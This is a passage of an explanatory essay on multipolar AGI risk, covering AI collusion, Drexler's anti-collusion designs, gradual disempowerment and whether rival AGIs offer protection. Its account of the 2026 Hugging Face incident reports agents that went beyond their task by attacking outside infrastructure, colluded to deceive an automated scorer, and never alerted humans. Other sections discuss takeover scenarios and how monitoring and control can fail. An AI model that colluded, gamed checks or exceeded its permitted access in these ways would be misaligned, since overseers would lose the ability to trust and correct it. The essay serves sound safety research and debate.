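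The historical record is more mixed than this. Siam kept its independence, though not all its territory, partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Colonial powers also fought each other repeatedly, often with local allies on both sides. The example does show that much depends on who takes part in the negotiations, and the owners of early AGIs can partly control that. A company can read its own system's reasoning, examine its weights and test it in thousands of invented situations, but it will not let a competitor's AGI do the same. For a time, an AGI's owner may therefore understand it better than a rival's AGI does, and Ruthenis's argument would favour the owner. The advantage would pass to the AGIs once they could mislead their owners and recognise each other's intentions from ordinary contact, but nobody knows how far beyond human ability they would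 have to be to do this.

### Copies of one model

Instances of the same model could meet all three premises much more easily. They share weights, so they also share any goal that concerns the state of the world, and even a million of them would not need to bargain over the outcome. Goals that refer to the instance itself are different, because two instances that each care only about their own test score want slightly different things.

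Instances can also predict each other's choices. Suppose a developer puts two instances in a prisoner's dilemma by asking each separately whether the other has cheated. If both stay silent each gets a payoff of 3, and if both inform each gets 1. A lone informer gets 4 and the instance it betrays gets 0. Suppose also that each instance believes its twin will make the same choice as itself with probability *q*. It can then expect 3*q* from silence, and from informing it can expect

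*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 3*q*.

Silence is better if *q* is more than two thirds. That threshold is easy to meet for two copies with the same instructions, but hard for a human and an AGI.

This reasoning does not hold under every theory of rational choice. One instance's silence does not cause the other's, so informing would still be the rational choice under a theory that counts only the consequences a choice causes. An AGI's behaviour will depend on which way of reasoning it learned in training. But copies might keep silent for a much simpler reason. They share the same training, so if one instance has learned to overlook its colleagues' cheating, all of them have.

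### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the argument relies on a mistaken picture of AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to treating every highly capable system as a single mind with its own goals, and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a particular job. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* returns to the resulting question of when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a superintelligent and entirely selfish AI.

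In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), his fullest answer, Drexler recommends giving the work to systems that differ in training and knowledge, have narrow tasks, little memory and opposed incentives, and can communicate only in limited ways. One system might propose a design, a second look for flaws in it, and a third audit both. A system that forgets each task after finishing it can't build a reputation for loyalty or hold others to their promises. If it also can't tell a real task from a test, it risks exposing itself every time it tries to find an accomplice.

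A rough calculation shows why numbers and differences matter. Suppose *n* AGIs with different goals are plotting to seize everything people own and divide it equally. The plot has a 50% chance of success if nobody reports it, and none if somebody does. Each member thinks that every other member will stay loyal with probability *r*. For each of them, joining is then worth

0.5 × *r*^(*n* − 1) / *n*

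as a fraction of everything at stake, and a larger reward would persuade it to report the others.

| The plotters | Chance that all the others stay loyal | Reward needed to make one report |
|---|---|---|
| 2 AGIs with different goals, each 90% reliable | 90% | 22.5% |
| 20 AGIs with different goals, each 90% reliable | 14% | 0.3% |
| 20 AGIs with different goals, each 99% reliable | 83% | 2.1% |
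| 20 copies with one goal, all certain to stay loyal | 100% | 50% |

People could hardly offer an AGI enough to betray a plot with one other AGI, though they could break up a large and varied group for far less. Ruthenis remarks that people can offer an AGI a couple more paperclips today while the other AGIs are discussing how to carve up the galaxy. Twenty copies of one AGI would be harder to bribe than two unrelated AGIs, because each copy regards the whole prize as its own. Even a reward of 0.3% of the world economy would be hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The AGI would also have to believe that it would receive the reward, and reporting a plot may reveal that it was tempted to join, in which case its owner may prefer to shut it down. All this assumes an AGI that always wants more. One that has modest wants, or cares only about its current task, might report a plot for very little.

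Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that it is presumptuous to think people could keep twenty much cleverer entities from an outcome all twenty prefer. Drexler wanted something closer to a proof before researchers gave up on promising methods because of a general point about cleverness. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing others that don't does not refute him. His logic is fair, but a developer still has to know which arrangements work and be willing to accept their drawbacks.

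One critic pointed out that copies of a model may have no reason to betray each other, that the most valuable uses of AI require constant internet access, and that leading models were all trained on much the same text. A single large model may also do a job better than a team of narrow ones. Drexler answered that developers should treat several copies as one source of information and never count their agreement as confirmation. Developers could still keep copies from sharing a clock, so that they couldn't time a joint action, or rerun a copy from a saved state under different conditions to see whether its answers changed.

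Yudkowsky conceded that fairly weak AGIs might fail to cooperate but asked how they would stop a stronger one, a question he raises about any weak AGI. Drexler would use the weaker systems to plan and build defences before stronger ones existed, while the defenders could still gather far more resources than any future attacker. His plan therefore requires his varied, carefully separated systems to become useful before somebody less careful finishes a single powerful one.

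### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents cooperated for days without permission, in the incident that ended with the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of how they did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them, but it provided free computing and set the scope of their inquiry.

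OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each from the rest. Every agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks. On 8 July one of them noticed that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and left one asking for ideas. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined in, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

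The agents wanted to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required proof for any task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained it improperly. Most of their later work went into deceiving this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn there how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 showed an interest in helping their peers or strengthening the group. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, so the agents could simply have handed in their false proofs.

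The agents organised themselves quickly. One took over the notes of another that was running out of time, and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, named owners for shared tools and let colleagues veto risky steps. These rules did not always work, as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another because of confusion over names, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one acted on a signature without checking it.

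Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of time, or that had already seen the proof improperly and so expected to fail. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these volunteers thought they were giving up very little. The agent that invented one kind of experiment removed its own version minutes before finishing because it thought the risk to its score was too high. Still, Wijk and colleagues found many agents that helped others with no clear benefit to themselves, and none that used the others' work without contributing.

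Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. But no agent alerted a human, and only three to six seem to have considered it. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

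The silence of all 1,200 agents is closer to one or two observations than to 1,200, because about 95% of them were instances of one internal research model and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. If the agents had been independent and each had even a 1% chance of raising the alarm, about 12 would have done so, and the chance of complete silence would have been below one in 100,000. Adding more copies of the same model therefore improves the chance of finding an informer less than adding independent agents would.

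### What the attack is evidence for

The attack confirms that instances of one model can cooperate on a large scale when nobody wants them to, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so without encouragement. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the research model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. The company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on OpenAI's public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, but Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim.

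The agents also had nothing to divide, so they did not have to solve the hardest problem in Ruthenis's argument. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked as well for one agent as for a thousand, and one agent's pass did not lower another's score. Rival AGIs that had to share a planet would have much more to disagree about. About 5% of the agents were instances of a second model, so different weights did not prevent cooperation, but both models had the same developer and all the agents were taking the same test.

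This was also not a direct test of Drexler's proposal. The agents were mostly copies, many of them ran for days with notes to draw on, and nothing in the test rewarded them for reporting each other. OpenAI nominally met only one of his conditions, the limit on communication, and the agents got around it. A developer who relies on keeping AIs apart should take this seriously, because these agents found each other within about a day, through a tool that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.

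The possibility of collusion also affects what anyone can know about the attack. Wijk and colleagues had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for people to read in that time, so they gave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. The researchers found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Some of their figures for the agents' motives come from classifications that they had no time to check carefully.

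One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, considers the attack a major warning and perhaps the last that people will get. Paul Christiano, also speaking for himself, draws a similar lesson in his 2026 Hinton Lectures. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and puts the chance at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people would be unable to stop them.

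According to the summary published with the lectures, the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. The transcripts support the first difference, since the agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but very rarely about evading humans.

How reassuring this is depends on why those two elements were missing. The agents may have had no conflict with people because nobody was keeping them from a passing score during those days. Christiano argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly. On that view, agents with the same goal could turn against people once people interfered.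 But an agent whose only goal is to pass a test has little use for lasting power over the world, and it might abandon its fellow agents for a guaranteed pass. A takeover plot would need many instances with a larger and longer-lasting goal than a score, and the Hugging Face agents showed little sign of having one.

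## The view that competition among obedient AGIs could displace people

People could also lose control of the world even if every AGI obeyed its owner, no AGIs colluded and nobody went to war. Companies and states would still compete, and those that let AGIs make their decisions might outgrow those that waited for a person to approve each one. On this view, organisations that neither need people nor produce anything for them could end up running the economy, although nobody wanted that.

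### The production web

Critch, who opposed planning for a pivotal act, tells the best-known story of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Competing technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances, work and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
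2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade mainly with each other, until together they need nothing from any company outside their "production web".
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
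5. The firms stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Since the web sells people plenty of cheap goods, nobody can prove in court that it harms them.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down.
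7. The firms no longer need to appease anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the web's business, and stricter countries must follow or fall behind. Each version ends the same way. He calls this a **robust agent-agnostic process**, meaning one that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off will rejoin the others. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant than persuading that person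 alone.

In the production web, the pressure to produce takes the place of the group's shared plan. If one company refuses to automate, its competitors take over its business, so Critch doubts that fixing or shutting down particular AIs or companies would be enough. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, adds that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do.

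The three versions show that the order of events hardly matters within the story. They are weaker evidence that competition would be this strong in reality, because Critch assumes that strength in all three. A group can also change course when it learns of a serious danger, as friends walking to a restaurant would if one of them learned it was on fire.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano made much the same objection in the comments. He argued that competition explains why companies produce and invest as much as they can, but not why shareholders stop receiving the proceeds. An AGI that served its shareholders well would automate and trade as fast as the others and spend its earnings as the shareholders wished. It would warn the board about where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as other machines work to secure electricity. The story therefore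 works only if AGIs fail to do what their owners want, or owners fail to agree on something they would all prefer.

Critch replied that he did have a failure of agreement in mind. He imagines an automated chief executive that at first meets regularly with the board to check that it is doing what they want. The board decides these meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board would like the others to stop doing this, but they never reach a deal.

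Christiano considers this chief executive plainly misaligned, because it keeps the board content with each decision while drifting away from what the board wants. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and points out that tiny losses can compound over a million decisions. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners cared about, and the losses compounded, 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. But losses compound like this only if nobody corrects them. If an AGI answers its owners' questions truthfully, they could undo a year's drift at once, provided they ask while they can still change course.

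The two also disagree about the cost of looking after people, which Christiano thinks is tiny. He estimated that somebody who saved 95% of their income, in an economy where the average was 99%, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is smaller, at just under a third. The table extends this calculation to owners who pay more to keep people fed and in charge.

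| How much slower the careful owner's wealth grows | Share kept after rivals grow 10-fold | After 100-fold | After 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 20% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

Christiano's estimate covers what people consume, but Critch's boards mainly lose time. If two AGIs can agree on a contract in a minute and a board needs a week to approve it, the loss from supervision could be far more than 4%. Christiano would answer that a well-aligned AGI doesn't need a weekly meeting to keep it from harming its owners. The loss therefore depends on how far owners can trust an AGI they aren't watching, which is the alignment problem.

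Christiano thinks the best way to prevent such outcomes is to make each AGI serve its owner better. Critch expects companies to do much of that work for their own benefit, and would rather have new researchers study how AGIs and their owners can bargain. In 2021 he estimated at least a 10% chance that cultures would race to give up control of their technology and that the race would end in human extinction this century. He estimated at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

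### Selection among AIs

Christiano's dilemma leaves open the possibility that competition itself causes the alignment failure. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it would. Natural selection requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. He thinks AIs will meet these conditions because companies will adapt them to different tasks, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. Millions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

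In Hendrycks's scenario, people at first check an AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, they stop checking to save money, and then give the AI vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Some users also impose weaker rules than others. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and more, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, less altruistic ones will displace them.

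He calls the resulting AIs selfish, but they need not have selfish motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement of the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at people's expense. Under this definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps its developer build a cleverer but less interpretable successor, even if the developer asked it to.

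The traits that competition favours in AIs depend largely on who selects them. Breeders have made dogs more obedient than wolves, and companies that buy AIs will also want obedience. They will replace an AI they catch cheating them, but may give more responsibility to one that cheats strangers on their behalf. Selection by customers should therefore favour AIs that are loyal to their owners and ruthless towards everyone else, at least while owners can still tell whether an AI is loyal. That is bad for the public, but it doesn't yet explain how the owners themselves lose control.

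### How institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states currently serve people tolerably well. They think this is partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because none of these systems could run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Companies pay people for their work and sell them things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does workers' influence over what companies make. Firms and individuals may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace those skills, because they expect it will soon, and this speeds up the replacement.

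Culture depends on people because ideas need human minds to spread. An ideology that ruins the societies that adopt it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit would weaken once AIs could create ideas and pass them to each other, since an ideology harmful to people could then outlast the people it harmed. AIs could also find ways of exploiting human weaknesses much faster than societies could learn to resist them.

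States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to educate its people, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which live on revenue from resources such as oil and often depend little on their citizens' consent. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

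People might hope to use one social system to repair another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. People may still be fairly comfortable, growing richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

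### Whether the owners would keep control

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed reply. He argues that if human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Their AIs can invest for them without supervision, so nobody has a competitive reason to let AIs own property. Most people could lose their influence, but it would pass to a small number of owners and officials. He thinks a future in which alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

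Davidson also asks how presidents and heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. Only a few dozen people hold such positions, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they should be able to make a bargain. A slow process would also give them time to understand the problem and respond.

Kulveit answered that formal power and real power often belong to different people. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends the money. Companies and governments would align their AIs with the institution, and the person nominally in charge might end up serving it. Another participant objected that English kings lost much of their power through rebellion and execution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. But later transfers of power were peaceful, and a ruler who sees what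 happened to others may give way without a fight.

One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might foresee the displacement of people and accept it anyway. A leader could enjoy wealth and power for a century in exchange for letting the AI do as it liked afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would put pressure on the rest, because anyone who wanted influence later would have to keep up with them now. Good advice also doesn't help people who don't want it. As another reader pointed out, Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them.

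A commenter was unsure which of two claims *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* makes. It could be that most people will never have AIs that represent them, or that people would lose power even if everyone had one and kept their property. Kulveit's answer to Davidson supports the first claim, which is much easier to defend. An AGI that faithfully serves a company is obedient in the sense its developer intended, but its obedience doesn't help the workers it replaces. The second claim requires owners to knowingly give up control or be unable to agree to stop. Either could happen, but Davidson is right that the argument gives too few concrete examples of what would force owners into that position.

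*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two of these scenarios, including Kulveit's. It notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. An interruption would give institutions time to adapt, but it would have to be longer than the pauses of 2026, since companies can keep replacing workers with the AIs they already have.

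### What the second AGI contributes

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, meaning that no single AI causes it through a single event. A lone owner of AGI could still hand over too many decisions out of laziness or greed, but could also keep those decisions without losing much. If human supervision made its wealth grow 20% more slowly, an owner with no rival would take 25% longer to reach any given level of wealth, but would lose nothing else.

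If a rival that starts out equally rich runs its AGI without supervision, then by the time the rival is 100 times richer, the careful owner is only 40 times richer and holds 28% of their combined wealth instead of half. The slower growth alone does not threaten the careful owner's survival, since it is still much richer than before. The danger is that the rival will use its advantage to take the careful owner's customers, buy up scarce resources or seize its property. Christiano similarly said that this kind of competition would do harm most obviously through war and insecure property rights. If the law protects the careful owner, a rival takes away much less of its freedom.

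This kind of competition does not strictly require a second developer. Hendrycks contrasts his gloomy scenario with one in which a single laboratory dominates the market and sells everyone the same benevolent AI. Its customers would still compete with each other, and each would be tempted to stop supervising its own instances. But the laboratory could impose the same rules on every customer, for instance by making all instances refuse to break the law. A second developer could attract customers who disliked those rules, and the first might then have to relax them.

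More rivals also make it harder to agree on limits. When Davidson tries to make the argument as convincing as possible, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AIs for particular markets. Two owners who both feared losing control would be much more likely to agree to keep people in charge.

There is little evidence yet that competition has gone this far. In early 2025, Kulveit and colleagues judged that companies had delegated only a small proportion of decisions to automated systems, mainly in trading, logistics and product recommendations, and that people still guided most economic activity. They recommend tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. This would test the argument much better than employment figures, because a company can dismiss half its staff while its human directors stay in full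 control, or keep all its staff and follow an AI's advice on everything important.

AI companies have gone further than that in their own work, as when OpenAI used other models to help supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. But the pauses of 2026 suggest that these companies could still slow down despite competition, at least for a few weeks after a public accident. Critch's boards would have to accept moving more slowly every week, without an accident to justify it.

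## The view that a second AGI is a protection

If there is only one AGI, people get one attempt at aligning it. If that attempt fails, nothing of comparable ability can expose the failure or resist the AGI. A second AGI with a different owner and different training might do both. For example, it could notice that the first was lying to its owner, or help a country that the first was trying to control.

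*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the non-profit Foresight Institute, which funds research on new technologies, lists the dangers of relying on one centrally controlled AGI. Whoever ran it could lock in their values permanently. The most ruthless people would compete hardest to run it, and thieves and saboteurs would have one target. A single organisation would also search less thoroughly for flaws in its AGI than a whole industry would. The public already finds problems in released models that the developers' testers missed.

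The essay adds that centralised power has historically accompanied totalitarianism. This is weak evidence about a world government, because there has never been one. Every totalitarian state has had foreign rivals, which sometimes defeated it and often left it alone. The essay also accepts that several AGIs would put dangerous weapons within reach of more people, and that any of the AGIs might try to take over. It claims only that people have neglected the case for having several AGIs.

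Several AGIs could also give people more than one attempt at alignment. When Yudkowsky argues that alignment has to work the first time, he assumes that the first failure is final. If other AGIs can restrain the one that failed, its developer can find out what went wrong and do better with the next, which is how people have solved most engineering problems.

### Five systems instead of one

Suppose developers build five equally capable AGIs, and each has a 70% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. If people are safe as long as a majority is aligned, they have an 84% chance of being safe, compared with 70% with only one AGI. But if a single misaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five must be aligned, and the chance falls to 17%. Whether having five AGIs is safer than having one therefore depends on whether the aligned ones can restrain the rest.

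Majority rule helps here only because each AGI is more likely than not to be aligned. If each had a 30% chance of being aligned, a majority of five would be aligned 16% of the time, and people would be better off with a single AGI.

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein nevertheless prefer several AGIs even when alignment usually fails. In *The Polarity Problem*, they imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would then probably be misaligned, but in a large population of AGIs, about a tenth would be aligned and could act as humanity's advocates. With 1,000 independent AGIs, the aligned share would almost certainly be between 7% and 13%.

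On average, a guaranteed tenth of the world's power is worth no more than a 10% chance of all of it. But the guaranteed tenth is much better for anyone who cares mainly about survival, provided that a tenth is enough to survive on. That condition is hard to meet, because the aligned AGIs would almost never be in the majority.

Having several AGIs gives much less protection if developers train them in similar ways. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each AGI has a 95% chance of being aligned if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Each AGI still has a 70% chance overall. The table compares this case with five independent systems and with five that succeed or fail together.

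| Aligned AGIs needed, out of five | Independent | Partly shared causes | Wholly shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.8% | 97% | 70% |
| At least three | 84% | 70% | 70% |
| All five | 17% | 40% | 70% |

When the causes of failure are partly shared, four extra AGIs add no protection under majority rule, because a majority of five is aligned no more often than a single AGI would be. They also add less danger than they would if the causes were independent, since the chance that all five are aligned is 40% rather than 17%.

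Yann LeCun is one of the best-known supporters of a balance between AIs, but his description of the industry counts against that view. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he complains that the leading laboratories poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, producing a monoculture. Five AGIs from such an industry may be closer to one attempt at alignment than to five independent attempts.

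### Whether one system would eclipse the rest

A second AGI protects nobody if the first can disable it or leave it far behind. If the first has a lead of *L* months and every system's capability doubles every *D* months, the first stays ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked about 100 people how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own research. Some 40% of them worked for leading AI companies. The typical answer was about three months.

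A three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every six months, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

People who expect several AGIs to survive think the slow end of this range is more likely. Training a new model takes months, and building chip factories and power stations takes longer, so the leader might complete only one round of self-improvement before its rivals began theirs. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the rivals will also tend to catch up. The leader must then use its better technology to gain control over everyone else. Winning elections or cornering a market would probably take longer than three months, though a cyberattack on rival laboratories might not.

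If no system breaks away early, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest. A leader with 1.4 times the power of each rival can beat any one of them, but two together are stronger than it is. If the leader has 8 times their power, nine rivals would be needed, and if it has 8,000 times, no realistic coalition would be large enough. The same pattern occurs in multiplayer strategy games, where whoever seems about to win soon has to fight everybody else.

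This arithmetic may overstate the coalition's strength, because intelligence doesn't always add up. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. A coalition of AGIs would be better than that crowd at pooling what its members know, but it might still lose to a single cleverer AGI.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several AGIs to survive but are less confident that they will. In their basic model, the first AGI attacks as soon as it can, and it ends up alone if

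*A* < *L* + *D*

where *A* is the time it needs to prepare an attack, *L* is how far the second AGI lags behind, and *D* is now the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the second AGI is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to defend itself, it survives only if the attack takes more than 18 days to prepare. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, and also that the lag is longer than the time needed to prepare an attack. Each of these would be enough to leave one AGI in charge.

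More AGIs make it less likely that one will rule alone, because an attacker must defeat all the others. If it has an independent 80% chance of defeating each rival, it has a 41% chance of defeating all of them when there are four and an 11% chance when there are ten. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is the first also has a reason to build defences before it attacks anyone, since an unseen leader may be about to attack it.

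Anyone who wants a balance of power should therefore want many AGIs to arrive close together. But in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, developers are most careless when the race is close. A close race makes it less likely that one AGI will rule the world but more likely that each AGI is misaligned.

### What the second-strongest AI could do

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 secretly infects most of humanity with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers the diseases with a chemical spray.

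In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps.

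He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. A clever attacker would design a disease to get around these measures, or release it before most buildings had them.

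Buterin does not expect people to win such a war cleanly, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. This is plausible for an AGI with a secure future, but less so for one that expects its owner to replace it within months.

He also says his defences will work only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control run them, the leading AI cannot hack them all at once, and it has not persuaded people that they need no defences. To guard against such persuasion, he would give people, or at least the most important decision-makers, their own AI that looks out for manipulation. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyst that is only slightly less intelligent.

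Buterin concludes that building up one dominant AI could make people less safe by removing the countermeasures they would need if it were misaligned. He wants capable AI to be widely available for the same reason. But he also wants superintelligence to arrive slowly, and he does not think releasing a model openly justifies speeding up progress at the frontier.

In *AI 2027*, however, the second AGI does not protect anyone. The leading American and Chinese systems strike a deal and build Consensus-1 together. Buterin's argument therefore depends on the second-strongest AI being on people's side, or at least unwilling to collude with the strongest.

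LeCun made a simpler claim in a 2024 interview with TIME, that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The interviewer objected that the police have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own very powerful weapons anyway.

The objection is stronger than LeCun's answer. Police usually win because they have far more people and equipment than any criminal, and because society survives the crimes they fail to prevent. A police force is much more like a singleton within its territory than like one power among several. Armies are a closer comparison, and those of similar strength have sometimes kept the peace and sometimes fought world wars. LeCun also assumes that the good AIs will be smarter. He expects well-meaning developers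 to stay ahead if everyone progresses as fast as possible, but being careful may slow developers down.

### Copying a misaligned AI's strategy

An argument from game theory gives a more precise reason to expect aligned AIs to hold their own. In noughts and crosses and many similar games, both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

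*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies this idea loosely to AI. Suppose people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and misaligned AIs control 1%. The aligned AIs can copy whatever the misaligned ones do to gain influence, with 99 times the resources. Those people should then expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future, or more if they cooperate to shut down the misaligned AIs. On this view, it is enough for aligned AIs to start with most of the resources, whereas Yudkowsky thinks somebody must prevent every dangerous AGI.

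The assumption is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because people do not yet know everything they will eventually want. Their AIs must therefore gain what Christiano calls flexible influence, which people can later use for any purpose. An AI that only obeyed narrow instructions might not gain it. For example, someone who wanted to get rich would need an AI that made money and kept that money under its owner's control.

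Christiano discusses eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may not solve alignment, in which case misaligned AIs would be better at thinking than anything on people's side. Among the others are these:

- A misaligned AI can threaten to kill people, or destroy the food and air they need, while people can make no equivalent threat against it.
- Safety may make an AI less capable, for instance because it has to wait for human approval.
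- People may quarrel with each other, or keep to laws and customs that misaligned AIs ignore.
- People may care less about the distant future and spend resources that a misaligned AI would save.

Some of these disadvantages matter much less than others. Suppose the aligned side starts with 99% of the resources but grows 20% more slowly. Once the misaligned side has grown 10,000-fold, the aligned side still has 94% of the total. If it grows half as fast, it has about half. If it starts with only 50% and grows 20% more slowly, it ends up with 14%. A side that starts with a large majority can therefore keep a large share even if its AIs are cautious and it wastes a good deal of effort, but its majority doesn't help if the misaligned side can kill everyone with the resources it has at the start.

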